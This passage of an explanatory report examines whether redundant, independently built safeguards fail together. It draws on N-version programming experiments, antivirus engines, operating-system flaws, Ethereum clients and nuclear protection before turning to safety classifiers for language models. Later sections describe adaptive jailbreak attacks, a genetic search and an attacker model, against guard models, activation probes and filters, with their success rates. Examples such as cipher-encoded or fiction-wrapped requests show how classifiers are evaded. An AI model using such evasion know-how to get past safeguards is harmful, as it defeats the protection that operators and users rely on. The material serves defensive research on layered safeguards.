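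- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

Debate and representation engineering have much less in common. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. The only failure mode they share in the table is dangerous generalisation from safety training. Dung and Mai therefore see promise in combining the two, if the techniques are compatible. They also argue that a technique with unusual failure modes can deserve research funding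 even if it fails more often than others.

The authors filled in the table by judgement, based on argument and a reading of the literature, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a human breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as not vulnerable to deception or to collusion between systems, but the authors write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. A count of shared failure modes also can't give the probability of joint failure, because it leaves out how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when the condition holds. The table covers ways of training a model, so it doesn't measure whether two safety classifiers miss the same attacks.

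## Experiments with independently built programs and circuits

The models show that separately written programs can fail together, but finding out how often they do takes an experiment. The best-known experiment tested N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write versions of the same program and the system takes a vote among the outputs.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

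*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 versions of a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program received up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane. It checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the work with each other but could consult any reference book.

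Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, so that the entrance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its values differed from the gold program's.

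The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a June 2026 blog post that reviews this experiment and a recent repetition.

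| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

To test whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation expected under independence. The result was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty between inputs can produce such an excess even if the students didn't influence one another.

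### Why the students made the same mistakes

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. All the shared faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university can't explain them.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. These comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, which changed the answer in borderline cases. This mistake made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. One version failed 231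 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures back to the code and found two explanations. In some cases, programmers had made equivalent logical errors because parts of the problem were harder than others. The students also gave very similar answers when a questionnaire asked which parts had given them the most trouble. In other cases, apparently different errors caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were special cases that created difficulties in several parts of the solution. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, an analysis of 20 other programs, likewise attributes coincident failures to both related and unrelated errors.

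Two safety classifiers could fail on the same input without sharing a weakness. One might miss a very long request in cipher because it can't decode the cipher, and the other might miss it because it processes only the beginning of long messages. Comparing how developers built the two classifiers would not reveal that both miss this request.

### The objections and the reply

The main supporters of N-version programming, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested their method properly. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

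Avizienis called the students' work a "casual programming process", and Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the acceptance tests only screened versions for the experiment. The students' programs had an average failure rate of 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that Kelly's test inputs may have been unusually difficult.

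The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults can't show how often programs fail together, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Researchers on a NASA project with 20 versions, in which Kelly took part, did test for independence and also rejected it.

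Avizienis and Lyu considered the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was 6 pages long and theirs was 64. Knight and Leveson reply, persuasively, that the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. Similarly, a very detailed policy with hundreds of worked examples makes classifiers more interchangeable, but it may also lead them all to look for the same things.

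Joseph also pointed out that if two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the vote has no majority, so the system at least doesn't act on an error. Knight and Leveson count this as a failure because the system still produces no usable output. This dispute doesn't arise for safety classifiers, which can miss an attack only by allowing it, so two classifiers that miss the same attack give the same verdict even if they fail for unrelated reasons.

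In a larger study, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote their own versions of the navigation software that NASA's project had used in 1985. Only four of the finished versions failed in 100,000 random tests. One pair failed together on 25 inputs and another on 32, compared with about 8 and 37 expected if failures were independent. Cai, Lyu and Vouk take these low numbers as support for N-version programming. But during development, the teams had repeated several of the mistakes made in the NASA project. Four teams forgot to cut a sensor reading down to 12 bits, as eleven NASA teams had done seventeen years earlier, in another country and another programming language.

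### Dependent failures and the benefit of redundancy

The experiment refutes the claim that the failures were independent, but it does not show that redundancy was useless, and Knight and Leveson explicitly reject that conclusion.

Their data show a large benefit from majority voting. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compares single versions with majority votes by every possible set of three. On average, a single version failed on 698 inputs per million and a vote failed on 37, 19 times fewer. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one input per million.

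For a unanimity veto, the relevant figure is how often two versions both fail. Two versions chosen at random from the 27 both failed on about 13 inputs per million. This is 36 times the rate expected if failures were independent, but the second version still failed on fewer than 2% of the inputs on which the first failed. An operator who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's reliability, though adding the second version would still have been the right decision.

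The benefit varies a lot between experiments. In the NASA data, which cover six conditions with different sensor failures, a vote among three versions failed 2 to 64 times less often than a single version. The gain was smallest in the condition where single versions were most reliable. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that the gain grows as versions improve, so several ordinary programs would be better value than one excellent program. Knight and Leveson's data broadly fit this argument, but NASA's contradict it. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that predicting which trend will hold is very hard, if possible at all.

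### Programs written by language models

N-version programming used to be limited to a few safety-critical systems because writing a program several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeats the 1986 experiment with coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. Five agents, using a total of 23 models, wrote the anti-missile program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed 200 random tests and were then run on a million more.

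Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty versions made errors in conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them if the triangle has an obtuse angle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. Of the 210 pairs of versions for which φ can be calculated, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

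A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting a single version that failed 10,469 times. Without that version, the average for single programs would have been 173. A longer entrance test would also have excluded that version, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 200 random tests about one time in eight but almost never passes 1,000. The eleven admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent had no failures, so any one of them would have done better than the average three-version vote.

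Shape of Code suggests that code from language models might not need to be extremely reliable if vendors made sure their models' mistakes were uncorrelated. Current models' mistakes are far from uncorrelated. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded the programs that failed three basic tests. A majority vote among five of the remaining programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. No combination of models beat the best single model, which was right 98% of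 the time.

Faulty programs failed together more on boundary cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues' score for shared failure rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on boundary tests. Part of the rise occurred because the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many boundary tests. The two scores correspond to φ values of roughly 0.7 and 0.8.

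The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same basic mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring its layout. A tester who looked only at the patterns would have thought these programs diverse, but someone who understood the mistake might have been able to construct an input that made most of them fail.

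Most of the twelve models were small or older, and the study left out the largest frontier models. Ron and colleagues used newer and stronger models and still found shared mistakes. One likely source of these mistakes is the human code that models learn from. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models tend to produce different types of bug, but these often overlap with common human errors. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven models completed code at points where programmers had made mistakes, and 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to the programmers' original ones.

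### Diverse circuits against hardware trojans

The program experiments involved no adversary, but chip designers have to consider one who may plant a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a circuit. A trojan typically has a trigger that activates under a rare condition and a payload that then alters the circuit's behaviour or leaks information. If the trojan is in the design file, every copy of the chip contains it, and a vote among identical copies can't expose it. In *Diversity for Microelectronics Lifecycle Security*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Hamlet, Mayo and colleagues (2018) investigated whether differing variants of a circuit could expose such a trojan.

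Their mathematical model takes a majority vote among three variants that each give a wrong output with probability q. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, or about 0.03% when q is 1%. The assumption of independent errors failed for programs, and the researchers warn that any use of diversity remains vulnerable to unknown weaknesses that all variants share. They also found that voting on each component of a circuit separately gives much less protection if even one component has no diverse variants, because that component limits the reliability of the whole circuit.

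Diversity can also disappear during production. When the researchers tripled whole circuits and added a vote, the average amount of logic on the chip did not increase, because the design software found and optimised redundant parts in the variants. This may have removed some of the intended differences. Voting component by component increased the logic by 65% on average.

The practical test instead used a neural network to pick out suspicious-looking parts of a circuit, and software then either deleted them or modified them at random. Each approach disabled 17 of 21 trojans. Random modification also affected two of the other four, and neither approach had any effect on the last two. These results are encouraging, but they come from changing the part of the circuit that held the trojan, so they don't show that independently designed circuits would outvote a trojan. The trojans were also standard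 benchmarks, which nobody had redesigned to survive this defence.

Hamlet and colleagues also calculated what a defender gains by changing the variants between an attacker's attempts. If one input in a million works, an attacker who tries all million against a fixed system is certain to find it. Against a system that changes randomly after every attempt, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts is still 63%. The defender gains more after the first success, because the attacker can reuse a successful input against the fixed system but has to start again against the changing one. An operator who swaps safety classifiers gets this benefit only if the attack is outside the common set.

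### From programs to classifiers

The experiment with 27 students isolates the effect of separate development unusually well, because everyone had the same specification and the researchers could check every answer. Separate teams building safety classifiers should also expect some shared failures, but it is much harder to estimate the size of the effect for classifiers from this experiment.

None of the million test inputs made more than eight of the 27 versions fail, so no nine versions all failed on the same input. But the inputs were random, and someone who knew that programmers tend to forget the 180-degree case could have written as many inputs of that kind as they liked. Six of the students' versions never failed, so a veto system that included one of them would have stopped every error in the test. Operators of safety classifiers can't expect to have such a member in their stack.

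Another difference is that the launch conditions were specified mathematically, and a gold program could settle whether an answer was right. Even exact specifications leave gaps, however. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes tests of 20 programs in which only two of the seven shared faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Ron and colleagues found that some agents had interpreted a condition about angles differently from how the reference program implemented it, and the resulting disagreements counted as failures.

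A policy on harmful requests has far more gaps of this kind, and it has no gold program. If two classifiers both allow a question about lock-picking, whether that counts as a coincident failure depends on who labelled the question. Anyone who repeats the experiment with classifiers should therefore measure coincident failures on requests that are clearly harmful under the policy, and report the disputed ones separately.

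## Records of diversity in deployed security and safety systems

Antivirus engines, the programs that check whether a file is malicious, have for decades faced inputs that attackers write, as safety classifiers do. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's instead use inputs that researchers generate. Rival companies develop the engines, and some organisations run several on every file and block it if any one flags it. This unanimity veto makes antivirus records the closest precedent for a stack of safety classifiers.

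### Gains from several antivirus engines

*CloudAV*, by Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, describes a system that sends each new program on a computer to a central service for checking. The service uses ten antivirus engines and two tools that run the file in isolation and record its behaviour. The researchers tested the ten engines on 7,220 malicious files from the year to November 2007. The table shows the share of recent files that every engine in a group missed, averaged over all groups of each size.

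| Engines in the group | Files from the last 3 months | Last month | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 36.9% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

On the newest files, a second engine caught about 45% of what the first missed. If the engines had failed independently at their individual miss rates, an average pair would have missed 16% of these files, not far from the actual 22%. All ten together would have missed about one file in 18,000, but they actually missed one in 18. An operator who measured only pairs would have judged the engines fairly independent and badly overestimated the protection from all ten.

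The choice of engines mattered as much as the number. The best group of three missed 6.4% of the newest files, only slightly more than all ten together. The worst group of three missed 30.9%, while the best single engine missed 21.4%.

Some of the files that all ten engines missed may have been corrupted and therefore harmless, and vendors disagree about whether to flag such files. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem by keeping only files that ran successfully on Windows. They collected 1,599 such files in 2008 with honeypots, decoy computers that invite attack. They submitted each file daily, for at least 30 days after finding it, to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many companies' engines. The study covered 32 engines.

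A file that arrives by hijacking a decoy is malicious whether or not any engine detects it, so this method can reveal files that every engine misses. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, reports that researchers often use VirusTotal itself to label files. With such labels, a file that every engine misses would probably count as harmless, and the engines would appear to have no misses in common.

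In the honeypot data, no file evaded all 32 engines, although 21 of them missed the hardest file at least once. No single engine caught every file on every day, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs did. Pairing weak engines helped very little, since 14 of the 15 pairs among the six weakest still missed more than 10% of submissions. Among the 14 strongest engines, 46 of the 91 pairs missed nothing.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, excluded the six weakest engines, which no sensible administrator would choose, and examined groups drawn from the other 26. A quarter of the pairs, 52% of the triples and 87% of the groups of five detected every file. At most 14 engines missed the same file on the same day, so any group of 15 always included at least one engine that detected it.

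### The files that most engines missed

*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with less encouraging results. The researchers collected 922 files in August 2012 and analysed 35 of 42 engines. Individual engines did better than in 2008, as 31 of the 35 missed fewer than 1% of submissions, compared with 16 of the earlier 26. Yet fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of triples caught everything. Up to 31 engines missed the same file, so a group needed 32 engines to be certain of catching everything.

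One such file has a large effect on these percentages. If 31 of 35 engines miss a submission, both engines miss it in 465 of the 595 possible pairs, so those pairs cannot be perfect however well they do on everything else. The share of perfect groups therefore depends mainly on the hardest files.

The best engines seem to have missed the same hard files as the others. Five engines each missed only one submission in about 20,000. At most 71 pairs of engines had no miss in common, so at least 89 of the 160 pairs that include one or more of these five missed the same submission. Almost none of the 160 should have done so if the five engines' misses were unrelated to other engines' misses. The exact number of pairs with a shared miss is uncertain because VirusTotal did not return every verdict.

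Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when difficulty is very uneven. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) in effect estimated the model's θ by calculating how often the engines missed each of the 2008 files. For the ten best engines, the miss rate was zero for at least three quarters of the files but stayed above one half for the hardest. Choosing better engines removed most of the ordinary misses but left some files about as hard to detect as before.

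The 2011 study also found that the share of imperfect groups fell faster than exponentially as the groups grew. The researchers hoped that a formula fitted to this curve could predict the performance of large groups from tests of pairs and triples. Part of the steep fall is arithmetic. If no file in the test evades more than 14 of the 26 engines, none can evade a group of 15, so the curve has to reach zero at that size. The curve gives no assurance about a new file that evades 20 engines. Cukier and colleagues' curve also appeared to have a different shape.

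### Attack families, shared samples and time

Attackers wrote all these files but did not design them to defeat a particular group of engines. An attacker who knew which engines an organisation used could buy the same ones and alter a file until it passed them all. The studies therefore measure performance against attacks in general circulation, and an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

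Counting files also overstates the number of attack classes. Some malware rewrites itself each time it spreads, so every copy looks like a new file. Gashi and colleagues found 1,054 files that had appeared only once and were probably of this kind. The files' structure placed them in 81 families. Engines that catch 1,000 variants of a few programs may offer little protection against a new method of attack.

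VirusTotal shares samples with the vendors, so the engines were not developed independently. The researchers' daily submissions may have helped vendors improve their engines during the test. A shared pool of samples makes all engines better at catching known malware, but leaves them with the same gaps where the pool lacks samples. The studies tested only the part of each product that matches files against known signatures, whereas complete products also monitor how programs behave. Adding behavior monitoring might reduce shared misses more than adding another signature engine.

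Diversity more clearly shortened the time during which a new attack works. Under a veto, a system is exposed only until the fastest vendor recognises the file. When Oberheide and colleagues replayed a year of updates for McAfee's engine, it eventually detected 5,147 of the 7,220 files, on average 48 days after they first appeared. CloudAV also keeps old files and rescans them after each update, which lets administrators find computers that an attack has already infected. An AI company could also rescan stored conversations with a new classifier, although by then the user would already have the harmful answer.

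Detection can also get worse after an update. In the 2008 data, one engine stopped detecting 586 files it had previously caught. Two of the ten engines with the lowest miss rates in 2012 also had such lapses. A test of how well a stack's members complement one another is therefore valid only for the versions tested.

### False alarms and failed engines

None of the honeypot studies measured false alarms, because every file in them was malicious. Oberheide and colleagues tested 12 harmless files, such as printer drivers and password-recovery tools, that had already triggered at least one engine. They varied the number of engines that had to flag a file before the system blocked it.

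| Engines that must agree | Harmless files blocked, out of 12 | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 6.1% |

Seven of the 12 harmless files were each flagged by only one engine, while only 1.4% of the malicious files depended on a single engine for detection. Requiring two engines to agree therefore removed most of these false alarms and missed few additional malicious files. It would probably miss more of the newest malware, which fewer engines recognise. The test can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, since the researchers selected files that had caused trouble. Still, it suggests that engines agree more about malicious files than about which harmless files to flag, so a system that lets any engine veto a file would produce more false alarms as engines are added.

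CloudAV ran in university computer labs for more than six months, and one of its alerts shows why some false alarms are hard to define. Several engines flagged PsExec, which both administrators and intruders use to run commands on another computer. The researchers decided that its use was legitimate after checking who had run it and what it had done. No classifier could have made that decision from the file alone. Likewise, some information is harmless to give to one person but dangerous to give to another, and a classifier cannot tell from the request alone which person is asking.

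CloudAV can judge a file using only some of its antivirus engines if one is slow or fails. This keeps users from waiting, but an attacker could get a malicious file through by crashing the only engine that recognises it. Antivirus engines have many security flaws of their own, so CloudAV runs each one in a disposable virtual machine. Engines are easy to replace because users' computers contain only a small program that forwards files.

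In these studies, diversity was present because a competitive market had produced it. No rule required the vendors to use different methods or data.

### Flaws that operating systems share

Records of security flaws cover many more products, but they are less direct evidence of whether one attack defeats several defences. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) asked whether a service running on several machines would be safer if each machine had a different operating system. They took 1,887 flaws recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database from 1994 to September 2010 and counted how many were shared by each pair of 11 operating systems.

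Related operating systems shared many flaws. Of the 343 flaws in Windows 2003, 253 were also in Windows 2000. Debian and Red Hat, two versions of Linux, shared 61, while NetBSD and Ubuntu shared none. When the researchers counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network and that were not in optional applications, more than half of the 55 pairs of systems shared at most one flaw.

Past flaws were a useful guide to choosing systems. The researchers used flaws published up to 2005 to select four systems with little in common: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. Over the next five years, only one flaw of the restricted kind affected two of the four. Four machines running Debian, the system with the fewest earlier flaws, would have shared nine flaws. An operator of safety classifiers could run the same kind of test by using old attacks to choose a stack and then counting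 shared misses on later attacks.

The most widely shared flaws involved common standards. Two flaws affected six systems each, and both concerned internet protocols that the systems implemented in similar ways. Another flaw, in the design of the protocol TCP, affected nine systems. Independent programmers who correctly implement a flawed design will all reproduce its flaw. Similarly, if a written policy fails to cover some harmful request, every classifier that follows the policy will allow it.

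Shared entries in the database can overstate how much weakness systems have in common. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013), Garcia and colleagues call it pessimistic to assume that one exploit works on every system with the same flaw, because an attacker may have to write a separate one for each. In *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Han, Gao and Deng studied application flaws published in 2007 and found that the same product usually had the same flaw on different operating systems, but the attack code mostly differed. Counts for whole product lines can also overstate the overlap because they combine versions from different years. Debian and Red Hat shared eleven flaws of the restricted kind, but most pairs of particular releases shared none.

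The counts can also miss shared weaknesses. The database contains only reported flaws, and a report may list only one system because nobody tested the others. Garcia and colleagues excluded 233 entries in the 2011 study because their details were missing or a vendor disputed them. Any of these could have involved a shared flaw. The 2013 article also cites a less favourable count, from an analysis of 2,356 security notices in which 21% of the flaws affected more than one vendor. That analysis covered all kinds of software, so its figure doesn't contradict the low counts for operating systems.

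Bug hunters and vendors chose what to examine, and the database doesn't record how often attackers succeeded. An operator can use the figures to help avoid closely related systems, but not to estimate the probability that one attack will defeat every system in a set.

### Ethereum's independently written clients

Ethereum, a public blockchain, shows how much the benefit of diversity depends on each implementation's share of users. Its validators are computers that vote on new blocks of transactions, and their owners put up money as a deposit. Several teams independently write the client software that validators run, all to the same specification. The community urges operators to spread across these clients, but the protocol doesn't require it.

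A block becomes final, and thus practically irreversible, once validators holding two thirds of the deposits have voted for it. If a client used by validators with more than a third of the deposits stops working, the network can no longer finalise blocks. If a client used by validators with more than two thirds accepts an invalid block, the network could finalise that block. Having five good clients therefore helps little if most operators run the same one.

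In December 2025, soon after Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade, a fault in Prysm, a client that roughly a fifth of validators used, overloaded the computers running it. Participation in voting fell to about 75%, and the network missed 248 blocks in about four and a half hours, but it kept finalising blocks because the other clients still worked. A similar fault in Lighthouse, which about half of validators used, would have halted finality.

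Ordinary network traffic exposed the fault, so the incident provides little evidence about an attacker who looks for a flaw common to all clients. Ethereum also combines implementations differently, since it needs most of its validators to agree, whereas a veto needs only one classifier to catch the attack. Market share would matter in another way among safety classifiers, because if most AI companies used the same guard model, one successful attack would work against most of them, even if good alternatives existed.

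Ethereum gives operators a financial reason to diversify. Validators that break certain voting rules lose part of their deposit, and the penalty grows with the number of others that do so at about the same time. A fault in a popular client can therefore cost its users more than the same fault in a rare one.

### Nuclear protection systems

Nuclear regulators require designers to deal with shared failures in advance. A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when measurements such as temperature or pressure become dangerous. It usually has several redundant channels, but if they all run the same software, one error can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

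The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance distinguishes six kinds of diversity:

- Design diversity uses different technologies or approaches to solve the problem.
- Equipment diversity uses different hardware, for example from different manufacturers.
- Functional diversity uses different physical actions, such as inserting control rods or injecting boron.
- Human diversity uses different people or organisations to do the work.
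- Signal diversity detects the same danger from different measurements.
- Software diversity uses different programs, for example with different algorithms.

For safety classifiers, hiring separate teams would be an example of human diversity. Reading the protected model's activations instead of its text would be closer to signal diversity, and limiting what the model can do would be closer to functional diversity.

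Under the regulator's approach, designers assume that a common software error has disabled the protection system and analyse what would happen in each accident the plant must withstand. If the error could prevent a necessary safety function, they must provide another way to perform that function, or a different function that gives adequate protection, and document why the same error is unlikely to disable it. They can also argue that the system already contains enough internal diversity or, for very simple devices, that testing has covered every possible case. In 2023 the Commission extended its policy to allow more use of risk estimates.

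The evidence is therefore mostly engineering analysis, which does not require measuring the correlation between failures. Measuring it would be almost impossible for events this rare. The method could still be useful for AI systems because it does not depend on predicting which attack will succeed. A company could assume that one attack has defeated all of its text-reading classifiers, then check which other safeguards would prevent serious harm.

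Experiments with reactor software support the concern about errors common to all versions. In the Project on Diverse Software, which Bishop's 1995 review describes, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection program. The researchers compared the finished programs and found seven faults, all caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Two of these faults appeared in two programs. In another experiment, with three programs, acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the faults from the shared specification. The specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults at first and 10 of the 18 that remained after testing.

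A follow-up with early versions of the three programs also found pairs of faults that never caused failures together. In one program, the faulty function could only produce a wrong 1, while its counterpart in another could only produce a wrong 0, so at least one was always right. Safety classifiers can't benefit from this when facing attacks, because every missed attack is the same error, a wrong "allow".

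The nuclear analyses cover accidents that designers and regulators chose, with no adversary searching for inputs that defeat the protection system. Operating without a common-cause failure would be weak evidence that diversity helps, because plants rarely need their protection systems in an emergency and have many other safeguards.

### Redundancy in European AI law

The European Union's AI Act mentions redundancy but does not require diversity. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or medical devices, to be accurate, robust and secure. Their robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" leaves the choice to the provider. Two identical copies of a classifier would be redundant in the ordinary sense, but they would protect only against failures such as a crashed server,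 not against an attack that fools the classifier.

The same article requires systems to resist deliberate attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including inputs designed to make a model err. A provider could use diverse classifiers to help meet this requirement, but the article does not require them or set a limit on shared failures.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, and the EU's 2025 code of practice offers a way to meet them. For models that pose systemic risks, the code calls for safety measures that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as filtering inputs and outputs. It does not call for several filters with different failure modes, so a company can follow the code with one strong filter, or with several that all miss the same attacks, provided it can show that its measures are robust enough for the risk.

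## Measuring whether safeguards around a language model fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a language model to find out whether they miss the same attacks. Their study first appeared in August 2026, and they revised it heavily in November. Unlike the antivirus researchers, they used adaptive attacks. They also argue that safeguards can fail together in three different senses, and that results from testing one sense cannot be used to draw conclusions about the others.

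### Three meanings of failing together

Testers use the word "behaviour" for each harmful answer they try to get from a model. To attack a behaviour, they try many prompts until one produces that answer.

The test that takes the fewest resources attacks each safeguard separately and records the behaviours it failed to stop. Comparing the records for two safeguards shows whether the same behaviours get past both. A second test gives both safeguards the same finished prompts and records which prompts get past each. Only this test provides the φ used in the formula for joint failure. The test that takes the most resources attacks the assembled stack and measures how often the attacker succeeds.

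The three tests can give different results. Suppose a request gets past classifier A when it is in cipher and past classifier B when it is inside a fictional scene. The behaviour gets past both classifiers, but neither prompt does. The behaviour also gets past the stack if a prompt combining the two methods works, but neither of the separate attacks tested that. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly.

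### The seven safeguards

Five of the safeguards can block a message:

- A likelihood filter blocks text that a language model finds very improbable.
- A token-anomaly statistic looks for unusual patterns on the surface of the text.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks both the request and the answer.
- One probe reads the protected model's activations at an early layer, and another reads them at a middle layer.

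The other two safeguards change what the model does but don't block anything themselves. A refusal-priming prompt alters the model's standing instructions. A perturbation aggregator makes four copies of the user's prompt, swaps a tenth of the characters in each, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put these safeguards around two small open models, Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. They tried to elicit 100 behaviours with two families of attack, a genetic search and an attacker language model, and repeated everything with three random seeds, for 300 attempts per safeguard. The attacker knew each safeguard and its threshold, and began each attack on a defended model with prompts that had already worked on the undefended one. An automated grader decided whether the final answer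 was harmful.

The genetic search succeeded against the undefended Vicuna in 74% of attempts. It succeeded in 3% with the guard model and 65% with the aggregator. The other five safeguards gave no measurable protection, each leaving the success rate between 72% and 75%.

### Running the same attack twice

Before comparing safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times against the undefended Vicuna to measure how consistent the attack's results were. The records of success for the three pairs of runs had φ correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. Since these runs had no safeguard, the correlation must come from the behaviours, the model, the attack and the grader. The φ between two safeguards would need to be clearly higher than this to show that they share a weakness.

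Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and none clearly exceeded the control. The two probes had the highest value, 0.026 above the control, but the three control values themselves differed by as much as 0.094. Without the control, the average φ of 0.585 would have looked like strong evidence of shared blind spots.

The safeguards could still share weaknesses that this comparison was too imprecise to detect. The 95% interval for a pair's φ in a single run was typically 0.34 wide, so the comparison could have missed a pair with a considerably stronger correlation.

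A more basic problem is that most of the pairs contain safeguards that did almost nothing. Attacking Vicuna behind the likelihood filter, the token-anomaly statistic or either probe was almost the same as attacking it undefended. Six of the 15 pairs combine two of these safeguards, so they in effect repeat the control. Only the priming prompt and the aggregator changed most of the model's answers, and φ between those two was 0.530. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about whether effective safeguards fail together.

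### Easy and hard behaviours

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how much of these correlations can be explained by differences in difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee proposed. They measured how easy each behaviour is to elicit by its success rate against the undefended model, then calculated the correlation between safeguards with that rate held constant. The average φ of the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. A statistical model that gives every behaviour its own difficulty gave a second estimate of 83%.

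The share depends heavily on the setting. On Llama-2 it was 34%, and on Vicuna under the attacker model it was 48%.

Joint failures are still harmful when difficulty explains the association between them, because an attacker who wants an easy behaviour gets it past both safeguards. But the explanation affects what to fix. Much of the difficulty here comes from the protected model, which gives some harmful answers more readily than others, so replacing one safeguard with a more unusual one might not help, while better safety training of the model might.

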